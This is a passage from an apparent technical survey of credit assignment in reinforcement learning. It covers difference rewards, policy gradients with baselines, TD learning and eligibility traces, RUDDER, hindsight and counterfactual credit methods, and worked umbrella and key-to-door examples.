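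Difference rewards also don't encourage an agent that turns up alone for a job that needs two. Removing that agent doesn't change the team's score, so its difference reward is 0. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes an existing fix called D++, which adds imaginary copies of the agent and measures how much the team's score would change.

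### Credit in teams of learning agents

To compute a difference reward, one needs the outcome of a situation that did not happen. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a widely known method from 2018, uses a critic to predict it. As *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out, the credit of agent $i$ is

$$A_i = q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid o_i)\, q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a')\big),$$

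where $\mathbf{a}$ contains everyone's actions, $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ everyone's but agent $i$'s, and $o_i$ is what agent $i$ sees. This is the agent's advantage with its teammates' actions held fixed. COMA compares the action with the agent's average behaviour rather than with its absence. If both people are needed for the prize, and each takes part half the time, then a successful attempt earns each of them a credit of 10 − 5 = 5. If either is enough and both take part, each gets 0.

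The critic is the weak point. Moghaddasi tested a COMA-style critic in a simulated wildfire that eight agents try to contain: four ground crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. The simulator can replay any moment with one agent's contribution removed and all the random events unchanged, so it can measure difference rewards directly. Agents trained on these one-step difference rewards had a damage score of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for agents that all received the team's reward. Agents trained with the critic did no better than those sharing the team's reward.

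The critics' predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the team's return. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the effects Moghaddasi measured by replaying those actions to the end of the episode. A critic can predict returns well and still get credit wrong because credit is a small difference between large numbers. If two actions are worth 100 and 100.5, predictions that are off by 2 have an error of only about 2%, but that is too large to tell the actions apart. The critic also learns only from the actions the agents took, so its data provide little evidence about the value of other actions. This is one simulated task, but it is good evidence that accurate value predictions don't guarantee accurate credit.

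Teams of language models are easier to replay because their shared state is often just text. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message with another that the agent might have written, then let the rest of the team continue from that point to the end. In a team of two, rankings of the alternatives based on four continuations per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Two copies of the reference correlated with each other at only 0.73, so the replays were close to the best measurable score. The extra runs take computation, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that this grows with the number of messages and the length of the record.

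Replacing a message also avoids a problem with deleting it. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each cover one region of a medical image, and another agent combines their work into a report. Difference rewards computed by deleting one region's text partly measured how well the combining agent handled missing text, which would never occur in normal use. Chen and colleagues' method still needs a record of everything that affects what happens next, and its guarantee no longer holds when a decision depends on external conditions that cannot be restored to an earlier state.

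## Learning from reward without a model of the environment

A direct way to measure an action's credit is to replay the episode with only that action changed, but this requires a simulator or a restorable state. Most agents have only the record of what they did and what followed. Some model-free methods credit an action with the rewards that came after it. Others use a learned estimate of how good the resulting situation is, and most methods in use today combine the two.

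### Policy gradients

A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ combines the agent's choices with the environment's responses, as in the proof in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

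The expected return is the sum of $p_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ over all possible episodes. Because $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish from the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by running episodes, without knowing how the environment responds to its actions.

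REINFORCE makes every action in an episode more likely in proportion to the return of the whole episode. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the example of chess with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every move in a won game becomes more likely, including the blunders. The updates are still right on average, because over many games blunders occur in losses more often than better moves do.

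The umbrella problem shows how noisy the estimate is. Suppose a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of taking the umbrella, $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and starts at 0, so the agent takes it half the time. The factor $\nabla\log\pi$ is ½ for taking the umbrella and −½ for leaving it. Without coin flips, every episode gives the exact gradient of ½, either as ½ × 1 if the agent takes the umbrella or as −½ × −1 if it doesn't. With 100 coin flips, the average is still ½, but the standard deviation is 5, and the estimate from a single episode has the wrong sign 46% of the time.

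An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so the agent can credit each action with only the later rewards, $G_t$. This removes about half of the total noise variance from the idle steps. It doesn't reduce the noise for the umbrella choice, because all the coin flips come after that choice.

### Baselines

The agent can also subtract a *baseline* $b(s)$ from the return, which can be any number that does not depend on the action. On average, the subtracted term contributes

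$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

so the estimate stays right on average whatever the baseline is. The noise can change a great deal, however. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 50 at the end of every umbrella episode. The bonus makes no difference to the best choice, but REINFORCE now strongly reinforces whichever action the agent took. The standard deviation of the estimate rises from 5 to about 25, and detecting the effect of the umbrella takes about 10,400 episodes instead of 400. Subtracting a baseline of 50 brings it back to 400. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) recommends always using a baseline.

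The usual baseline is the value of the state, which turns the credit into an estimate of the advantage. According to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), using the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. Some methods for language models don't need a learned value function for the baseline, because they compare each answer with other answers to the same question.

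A baseline removes only the part of the return that the agent could have predicted before it acted. In the original umbrella problem, the expected return at the start is zero, so a state-value baseline does not change the noise on the umbrella choice.

### Temporal-difference learning

*Temporal-difference learning* (TD learning) uses later predictions to correct earlier ones before the final outcome is known. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) gives the example of a forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method immediately raises its prediction for days like Monday, whereas a conventional method waits until Saturday and compares each forecast with the actual weather.

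For values, the change in prediction is the *TD error*, and the agent moves its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of it, the *learning rate*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t), \qquad v(s_t) \leftarrow v(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t.$$

Without discounting, the TD errors from step $t$ to the end of the episode add up to $G_t - v(s_t)$, the difference between the actual return and the prediction. TD learning therefore divides this difference among the steps at which the prediction changed. Sutton counted Holland's bucket brigade and Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program among the earlier methods of this kind.

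TD learning has an advantage when a new action leads to a familiar situation. Suppose a chess program tries a new opening, reaches a position it has seen 1,000 times and won from 300 times, and then happens to win. A method that uses the return would credit the opening with a win, while TD learning would credit it with about 0.3. TD learning's estimate is better because it draws on a thousand other games.

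*Q-learning*, which *Learning to Play* (2026) credits to Christopher Watkins, applies the same idea to action values:

$$q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s_{t+1},a') - q(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Q-learning uses the maximum value over the next actions, so an action gets credit for what the agent could achieve afterwards, even if the agent goes on to do something worse. In Li and colleagues' task, for example, choosing the "skill" branch has an advantage of zero while the agent acts at random, but Q-learning values that branch at 1 as soon as it has learned the last choice, whatever the agent usually does there.

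But taking the maximum also favors estimates that are too high by chance. On the "luck" branch, where a coin flip sets the reward, both last actions are worth 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.5 by about 0.11, and the larger of the two averages about 0.56. So Q-learning slightly overrates the branch where actions make no difference.

### How far credit travels in one episode

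An agent always passes through a chain of ten states in order and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the last. Rewards are not discounted, so the true value of every state is 1. The learning rate is 0.1, and all value estimates start at zero.

In the first episode, one-step TD learning changes only the last state's value, which becomes 0.1. The second-to-last state stays at zero because its update came before the last state's value changed. In the second episode, its value moves a tenth of the way from zero to 0.1, which gives it 0.01. Credit moves back one state per episode, as in the bucket brigade, so the start state's value first changes in episode 10, by $0.1^{10}$, or one ten-billionth.

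*Eligibility traces* speed this up. The agent keeps a trace for each state, a number that it raises by 1 when it visits the state and multiplies by $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. Each TD error then updates every state's value in proportion to its trace. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the start of the chain has a trace of $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ when the reward arrives, so its value rises to about 0.039 in the first episode. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives one-step TD learning. In this chain, setting $\lambda = 1$ has the same effect as *Monte Carlo* learning, which moves every value towards the actual return.

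| Method | Value of the start after episode 1 | First episode in which it passes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD learning | 0 | 97 |
| Traces with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.039 | 15 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.1 | 7 |

Sutton chose exponential fading partly because it lets the agent update the traces at each step without storing the episode. Traces are harder to combine with Q-learning, because the rewards that follow an exploratory move are weak evidence of what the best policy would have earned. Watkins's version therefore resets the traces to zero when the agent makes such a move. Theory has developed slowly for learning from another policy's data. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that TDC, a variant of TD learning, converges with traces. Earlier proofs covered only versions with an added projection step.

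### Bias and variance

Monte Carlo learning performs better on this chain because nothing in the chain is random. If every step also adds a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, the return from the start includes ten random rewards. Even after long training, the Monte Carlo estimate of the start's value then keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The standard deviation is about 0.4 with one-step TD learning, because each update combines only one new random reward with an estimate already averaged over many episodes. That averaging also makes one-step TD learning slow.

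This is a tradeoff between *variance*, the error due to chance, and *bias*, the error that remains when chance averages out. Actual returns have no bias but high variance. TD targets have less variance, but they are biased as long as the value estimates are wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse because more data can overcome variance, whereas a biased method can settle on a poor policy however much data it gets.

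### Actor-critic methods

An *actor-critic* method trains a policy, the actor, by policy gradient and uses a critic to assign credit. In the simplest version, the TD error replaces the return. With a perfect critic, the average TD error for an action equals that action's advantage.

In the umbrella problem with a random policy, a perfect critic assigns a value of 0 to the start, +1 to the walk with an umbrella and −1 to the walk without one. Taking the umbrella therefore immediately produces a TD error of +1, which the coin flips don't affect, so a single episode gives the exact gradient for the umbrella choice. But if the critic still assigns zero to everything, the umbrella gets no credit, and the last step before the rain gets all of it. The critic has to learn its values from the same noisy episodes, so unless it can generalise between situations, it has to do the averaging that the actor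 would otherwise have done.

Schulman and colleagues' *generalized advantage estimation* adjusts how far the actor relies on the critic:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the TD error. At $\lambda = 1$ it is the discounted return minus the critic's value, so the critic is only a baseline and its errors cause no bias. Discounting also reduces variance, but if the goal is to maximize undiscounted reward, it introduces bias even when the critic is perfect. Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$, probably because lowering $\lambda$ introduces far less bias than lowering $\gamma$ when the critic is reasonably accurate. Using this estimate, they trained simulated two-legged robots to run with the equivalent of one to two weeks of real-time experience.

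*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that deep Q-networks, which replace the table of action values with a neural network, still learn from TD targets. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used actor-critic method, often computes its advantage estimates from TD errors.

### RUDDER and the cost of delay

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, analysed how delay slows both kinds of learning. For TD learning, they proved that the first update to reach a state shrinks exponentially with the state's distance from the reward, and that traces also fade exponentially. Over the 100 steps of the umbrella walk, a trace with $\lambda = 0.9$ falls to about 0.00003. For Monte Carlo learning, a chance event late in an episode adds variance to the return of every earlier state that could lead to it. The number of such states grows exponentially with the delay at first,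 then linearly once the event affects every state the agent could have been in.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that TD learning needs exponentially many updates to correct its bias. A tiny first update doesn't establish this. On the ten-state chain, the first update to the starting state's value is one ten-billionth, yet that value passes 0.5 after 97 episodes, and each extra state adds about ten more. The learning rate strongly affects this result. With a rate of $1/n$ in episode $n$, each value is the plain average of its past targets. The same chain then takes roughly 9,000 episodes, and each extra state multiplies that number by about 2.7. Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite an earlier proof of this exponential slowdown. Their own claim for fixed learning rates concerns agents that take varying, random routes.

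Their remedy is to move the reward. They replace a single reward at the end of the episode with smaller rewards along the way, without changing the total, so the best policies remain the best. Ideally, the new reward for a step has an average of

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}] = q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

where $q^\pi$ refers to the original, delayed reward. Each step then pays for the change it made to the expected outcome, and nothing that happens later changes on average. To judge an action, the agent needs only the average of its immediate reward.

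RUDDER approximates this with an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps. After each episode, the network learns to predict the final return from each point in the episode, and the difference between successive predictions becomes the reward for that step. In an umbrella problem that gives the whole return at the end, the prediction should jump when the agent takes the umbrella and again at every coin flip, so taking the umbrella gets its own reward, separate from the effects of the flips.

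The network can also learn from fewer episodes than simple averaging, because its input includes the coin flips. If the return is the sum of the umbrella's effect and 100 visible flips, about a hundred episodes are enough to work out every term exactly, compared with the 400 needed to average out the flips. This only works if the agent can observe the source of the noise. It can also fail if the final state shows that the agent is dry, because the network can then predict the return without using the decision that kept the agent dry. RUDDER therefore feeds the network the changes between successive states.

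One of the 2018 experiments closely resembles the umbrella problem. The first action decides a bonus, random events add to or subtract from the total, and the agent receives everything at the end. The average number of episodes needed to learn the right choice was:

| Method | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 35 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,850 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 50,464 |
| Q-learning with traces | 66,141 | 383,422 |

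When the delay became 3.5 times as long, Q-learning took 5.8 times as many episodes and Monte Carlo took 4.6 times as many, while RUDDER hardly slowed down. This is strong evidence for RUDDER on this kind of task, but the figures don't show the exponential advantage over Q-learning that Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe.

The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. With RUDDER added, PPO learned faster on 32 games and slower on 20, and by the end of training it scored higher on 29 and lower on 23. The clearest gains came on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues had selected for their delayed rewards, such as *Bowling*. They warned that RUDDER might not help when rewards are immediate, has trouble with very long sequences and can create misleading rewards.

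Several methods have since redistributed rewards in other ways. Pignatelli and colleagues describe SECRET, which assigns credit using the attention weights of a transformer trained to predict rewards, and synthetic returns, which assume that a single earlier state and action deserves the credit. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists simpler alternatives. One of them, IRCR, gives every step of an episode an equal share, the obvious approach that Minsky considered in 1961. IRCR relies on averaging over many episodes to tell the actions apart.

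Three papers from 2026 apply the idea in new settings. *RREDCoT* redistributes rewards over the written reasoning of language models, and *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* does so over the turns of a conversation. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* passes reward back along a graph that links outcomes to the events that explain them. Pignatelli and colleagues found that redistribution consistently improved on TD learning in the experiments they surveyed, but they found no formal guarantee that it assigns credit better.

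### What these methods assume instead

None of these methods needs to predict the next state, but each makes assumptions that do some of the work of a model:

| Method | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | Complete episodes from the current policy, and enough of them for chance to average out |
| One-step TD learning | Situations that recur or resemble each other, and a state that contains everything relevant to the future |
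| Q-learning | The same, plus enough trials of every action in every state |
| Eligibility traces | Effects that mostly arrive within about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps, or else the same as for one-step TD learning |
| Actor-critic | A critic whose errors are small compared with the differences between actions |
| RUDDER | Complete episodes, and a return that is predictable from what the agent saw and did |

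The assumption about the state is easy to miss because it can fail without any visible sign. Suppose the agent puts the umbrella in a closed bag and, during the walk, observes only how far it has gone. Every step looks the same with and without the umbrella, so one-step TD learning gives both cases a value of zero, halfway between +1 and −1. Neither umbrella choice then gets credit, however many episodes the agent runs.

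REINFORCE still learns the right choice in about 400 episodes, because it uses the actual ending of each episode. Traces with $\lambda = 0.9$ can learn it only in principle, because the ending counts for less than 0.003% of the credit. One-step TD learning needs a memory of whether the agent packed the umbrella, which would make the two walks different states again.

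## Credit as cause and effect: hindsight and counterfactual methods

In the closed-bag umbrella problem, REINFORCE credits the choice of umbrella with every coin flip on the walk. A person looking back on a single walk would see that the umbrella kept them dry and had no effect on the coins. Several methods try to give learners this ability by working back from the outcome to the actions that could have caused it.

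### Three questions about an action

A learner can estimate what tends to follow an action, what the action causes, or what would have happened this time if it had acted differently.

The first two questions have different answers when something the learner can't see influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella when the forecast is bad. In a record that omits the forecast, rain often follows taking an umbrella, but leaving the umbrella at home wouldn't prevent the rain. The second question is *interventional*, because its answer is what would happen if someone set the action directly, and the third is *counterfactual*.

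*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference between the three questions with a casino that exploits its customers' inclinations. Gamblers would triple their payout rate by playing whichever of two machines they feel less drawn to. Suppose the rate is 15% on the machine a gambler feels drawn to and 45% on the other, and half the gamblers are drawn to each machine. In records of ordinary play, both machines have a 15% payout rate. If gamblers are assigned machines at random, both have a 30% rate. Gamblers can learn how to get the 45% rate only by asking the third question, what someone drawn to one machine would have won on the other.

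| Question | Estimates that answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| What tends to follow the action? | Averages over past records | Records of actions and outcomes |
| What does the action bring about? | Action values, advantages and the hindsight ratios described below | Trials of every action, with no hidden influence on both the choice and the outcome |
| What would have happened this time? | Counterfactual returns | A model of how chance enters, or later information that the action did not affect |

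An agent that learns from its own actions usually meets the second requirement, because its policy depends only on what it sees and on its own random choices. Mesnard and colleagues therefore classify action values as interventional. An agent that learns from recordings of human drivers may not meet the requirement, since the drivers may have reacted to things missing from the recordings.

### Hindsight ratios

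A value function predicts outcomes from actions. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse this. They train a classifier to estimate $h(a \mid s, s')$, the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it later reached state $s'$. Dividing by the policy's own probability gives the *hindsight ratio*, which by Bayes' rule equals

$$\frac{h(a \mid s,s')}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s)}.$$

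The right-hand side is the chance of reaching $s'$ after action $a$, relative to its chance under the policy as a whole. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to reaching $s'$. The advantage then becomes

$$A^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) - r^\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\Big(\frac{h(a \mid s,s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)}-1\Big)\gamma^k r_k\Big],$$

where $r^\pi(s)$ is the policy's average immediate reward. Any later reward with a ratio of 1 drops out.

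In the closed-bag version of the umbrella problem, an agent that takes the umbrella half the time has these ratios:

| Later observation | Reward | Ratio for taking | Ratio for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any step of the walk | +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ended dry | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ended wet | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The coin flips no longer affect the credit. If the agent ends dry, taking the umbrella gets a credit of (2 − 1) × 1 = +1 and leaving it behind gets (0 − 1) × 1 = −1. If the agent ends wet, the credits are again +1 and −1. Every episode therefore gives the exact advantage of both actions, including the one the agent didn't take.

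This assumes the ratios are exact. If each walk ratio is off by 0.1, the flips add noise again, with a standard deviation of 1 point, compared with 10 for REINFORCE. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that the classifier should still be easier to learn than a full model of the environment, because it only has to choose among a few actions, not generate future states. The method is model-free by the usual definition, but someone could use the ratios to predict that leaving the umbrella never leads to a dry ending, which is part of what a world model would provide.

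Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks, with 100 runs each. In one, which has the structure of the closed-bag problem, an actor-critic that relied on value estimates within the chain failed to learn. An actor-critic that used full returns succeeded but got worse as random rewards were added, while the hindsight method was the most robust to them. Another task had a shortcut straight to the goal. The hindsight method kept accurate estimates of the shortcut's advantage even when the policy rarely took it, because episodes on the long route also provided evidence about the shortcut.

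A second version of the method conditions on the total return $G$ instead of a later state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,G)}\Big)G\Big],$$

averaged over episodes in which the agent took $a$. With 100 coin flips, a return of 7 raises the probability that the agent took the umbrella only from 50% to 53.5%. Learning such small differences takes a lot of data, and on the delayed task this version did about as well as the ordinary baseline.

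It can also be biased. The formula requires every return that the policy can produce to be possible after action $a$. Suppose one action always earns 3 and another always earns 5. The action can then be inferred from the return, so $h = 1$. If the policy chooses the worse action with probability $p$, the credits are $3(1-p)$ for that action and $5p$ for the better one. An agent following this gradient would settle at $p = 3/8$, where the credits are equal, and keep choosing the worse action three times in eight.

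### When the state reveals too much

If the agent carries the umbrella in its hand, its credit assignment gets worse even though it sees more than before, because every state on the walk now shows which choice it made. In an umbrella episode, the ratio is therefore 2 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it at every step, and the sum includes all the coin flips again. An umbrella episode with a return of 7 gives taking the umbrella a credit of 7, exactly as REINFORCE would.

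Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) prove in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that a slightly simplified form of hindsight credit assignment is identical to REINFORCE if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Camera images and continuous measurements come close to this condition, because almost any action changes some detail of what the agent later observes.

Their solution, *counterfactual contribution analysis* (COCOA), replaces the later state with a rewarding outcome $u$, and measures

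$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{h(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1.$$

The outcome $u$ can be the size of the reward or learned features of whatever produced it. The method is unbiased if $w$ is exact and $u$ contains everything relevant to the reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with one decision and rewards only at the end, variance is lower the less information $u$ contains about past actions, so using the reward alone is best in theory.

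The umbrella problem shows why it may not be best in practice. A dry ending gives a reward of +1, and so does a lucky coin flip. An agent receives on average 51 rewards of +1 with the umbrella and 50 without it, so the umbrella makes this reward only 1% more common than the policy's average. With exact coefficients, these small effects add up to the correct credit of +1 in every episode. But the count varies by about 5 per episode, so detecting the difference takes 200 episodes of each choice, as many as simple averaging needed. Features that distinguish a dry ending from a coin flip avoid this problem.

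Meulemans and colleagues tested both versions of COCOA on a one-dimensional key-to-door task, with 100 steps of apples of varying value between the key and the door. Given exact coefficients, the reward version solved the task almost immediately, while the original hindsight method barely beat REINFORCE. Because the state included whether the agent had the key, the original method credited picking up the key for the apple rewards too. When neural networks learned the coefficients, both COCOA versions still learned the task in fewer episodes than the other methods, over 30 runs. When one kind of apple gave the same reward as the treasure behind the door, only the reward version of the two got noticeably worse.

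Despite the method's name, its coefficients are interventional, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge. They compare how often an outcome follows each action, without holding fixed the chance events of a particular episode. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) also uses interventional quantities, but as differences instead of ratios. It assigns positive numbers to future events that an action makes more likely and negative numbers to those it makes less likely. For taking the umbrella, the numbers would be +½ for ending dry and −½ for ending wet. Multiplying each number by its reward and adding the results gives ½ × 1 + (−½) × (−1) = 1, and the same numbers would still work if the rewards changed.

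### Learning the ratio in practice

The hindsight probabilities depend on the policy, which changes throughout training. In *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) found that the learned classifier had difficulty tracking these changes. With perfect hindsight probabilities, the method clearly beat the standard baseline on all of the thesis's tasks, so the problem was the classifier's estimates. Extra training on episodes from a different policy could make these estimates worse.

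In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that a direct implementation with neural networks barely learned to play Atari games. Besides the slow classifier, they identified a problem with negative returns. Until the classifier has learned to use the later state, a negative return pushes the policy towards whichever action the classifier gives the lowest probability, and the policy can collapse onto that action.

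They made three changes:

- The classifier starts from the policy's own probabilities and learns only a correction, so the ratio is 1 until there is evidence otherwise.
- TD errors replace the rewards, which prevents long runs of negative returns.
- In some runs, a cap stops the hindsight probability from exceeding three times the policy's probability.

Across 32 games, the repaired method beat a standard actor-critic on 10, matched it on 8 and did worse on 12. It never improved on random play in the other 2. One of its best results was on *Carnival*, a shooting gallery, where it learned to hit a valuable, mostly hidden target that the actor-critic ignored. But the classifier mostly credited recent actions and gave distant ones nothing. An actor-critic that cut off credit after five steps did equally well on one game, though no fixed cutoff matched the learned credit on another.

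The return version has a different problem, because it divides by a learned probability that can be close to zero. Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023), in *Hindsight-DICE*, examined one square of a small grid where going left leads into fire and going right leads to a diamond. The computed ratio $\pi/h$ ranged from 0.006 to 4.019. Their repair estimates the ratio indirectly and, at its default setting, keeps it between 0 and 1. Putting their published ratios into the advantage formula gives these credits:

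| Action | Final return | Credit with direct ratio | Credit with repaired ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into fire | −100 | −99 | −86 |
| Right, to diamond | −100 | +302 | −86 |
| Left, into fire | 69 | +68 | +68 |
| Right, to diamond | 69 | −65 | +68 |

The direct credits are erratic, and the last one penalizes a good move even though the result was good. The repaired credits are stable but nearly the same for both actions.

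The repaired method still learned faster than PPO and reached higher returns on most of the delayed-reward tasks, including a simulated moon landing, though with only three runs per task. Velu and colleagues also found that training the hindsight networks up to 50 times less often than the policy hardly affected performance. Together with the table, this raises the possibility that much of the gain came from something other than better credit for individual actions, but the table covers only one square at the end of training, which isn't enough to settle the question. Velu and colleagues expect the method to struggle when returns are always 0 or 1, because such returns carry little information about the actions.

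### Subtracting luck

An ordinary baseline can use only what the agent knew before it acted, but Mesnard and colleagues' *counterfactual credit assignment* also uses what the agent learned afterwards. In their example, Alice, a beginner, plays football badly but wins because a teammate she has just met turns out to be excellent. Her chance of winning looked like 50% before the game, so an ordinary baseline would credit her play for the win. Given how good the teammate was, a win was likely anyway, so her own actions deserve little credit.

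The method summarises the later events in a quantity $\Phi$ and subtracts the expected return given both the state and $\Phi$:

$$\text{credit} = G - v(s,\Phi).$$

If $\Phi$ is independent of the action in that state, the resulting policy gradient is correct on average, and the credit varies no more around zero than with an ordinary baseline. In the umbrella problem, $\Phi$ could be the sum of the coin flips. If the flips add up to 6, the expected return is 6, halfway between 7 with the umbrella and 5 without it. Taking the umbrella then gets a credit of 7 − 6 = +1, and leaving it gets 5 − 6 = −1. These credits are the same for any sum of the flips.

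If $\Phi$ also reveals whether the agent ended dry, the baseline predicts the return exactly and the credit is always zero. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because the agent attributes everything to chance. A partial leak reduces the credit. If $\Phi$ contains a hint about the umbrella that is right 75% of the time, the average credit for taking the umbrella falls from 1 to 0.75. If the hint is right 90% of the time, the credit falls to 0.36.

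To keep $\Phi$ from leaking information about the action, Mesnard and colleagues train two networks against each other. The first computes $\Phi$ from the whole episode and is trained to make it predict the return well. The second predicts the action from the state and $\Phi$, and the first is penalized whenever $\Phi$ improves that prediction. The independence of $\Phi$ from the action therefore depends on how well the second network detects leaks.

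In a one-step task, the agent had to match a number between −10 and 10. Random noise altered its reward, and it then received feedback that mixed the number, its action and the noise. An ordinary policy gradient got much worse as the noise increased, while the new method was largely unaffected. With very little noise, however, the new method did worse than the policy gradient, because small leaks led it to attribute some of the agent's own effect to chance. Weakening the penalty for leaks made performance much worse.

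In a harder key-to-door task, ten apples were worth 1 or 10 points each, depending on the episode, and opening the door was worth 1 point. The standard actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while the new method learned to do so quickly and consistently. In another test, each episode mixed several tasks whose rewards arrived later and out of order. The new method solved all of them within 500 million steps, but the actor-critic had not learned the tasks with small rewards after 2 billion.

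### Replaying the same luck

To estimate a counterfactual in full, the learner infers the chance events behind what it saw, changes the action, and works out what would have happened given the same chance events. This requires a *structural causal model*, which specifies how each outcome depends on earlier events and on separate sources of chance.

Data from episodes can't always identify that model. Suppose an agent takes the umbrella and gets a return of 7. In one possible world, the same coins would have fallen the same way without the umbrella, and the return would have been 5. In another, there are separate coins for walks with and without an umbrella, so the return without one would have averaged −1. Both worlds produce identical records, because each walk shows only one set of coins.

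Mesnard and colleagues avoid modelling the environment by limiting the question to what $\Phi$ captures. They prove that $q(s,a,\Phi)$ is then the correct counterfactual return, provided that $\Phi$ is independent of the action because of the causal structure and not by coincidence.

Li and colleagues instead simulate alternatives and divide the credit among an episode's actions with Shapley values. Their method replaces some of the actions with new choices from the policy and reruns the episode. It reuses the original chance events wherever the new episode has the same state and action as the old one, and draws new ones elsewhere. They point out that any Markov decision process can be represented this way without changing its best policy. But the rule in effect assumes the world with separate coins. If the state shows the umbrella, changing the first choice changes every later state, so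 the simulation redraws all 100 flips and the comparison is as noisy as one between two separate walks.

The method works better when the altered episode stays close to the original. Li and colleagues tested it on a 100-step version of their skill-and-luck task, with 50 runs per setting. Without added noise, several older methods matched or beat it. When noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, it beat all of them, including the hindsight methods, RUDDER and PPO. Under the paper's rules, the noise should cancel when the simulation changes only the last action, but not when it changes the first.

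In a second test, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while resisting small immediate rewards. Every run began with one successful episode in memory, so the agent didn't have to discover the solution itself. All the older methods had failed by the time chains reached 15 choices, while the new method, combined with a memory that replays important parts of episodes, kept learning on longer chains. But it needed 16 simulated episodes for each real one, and it lost its advantage when Li and colleagues counted those too.

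### How people credit events they did not see

People also use later information to assign credit. Someone who falls ill after eating two dishes may learn the next day that one of them was spoiled, and then avoid only that one. *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* (Moran, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which participants were at first unsure which lottery had produced an outcome. They later received information that, combined with what they knew about the task, let them infer which lottery was responsible, and they then gave that lottery more credit.

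Moran and colleagues interpret this as cooperation between a model-based system, which infers what happened, and a model-free system, which uses that inference to update the value of the right option. This resembles the first step of counterfactual reasoning, inferring hidden events from what followed. It doesn't require the other two steps, since participants could update the lottery's value without imagining what another lottery would have paid.

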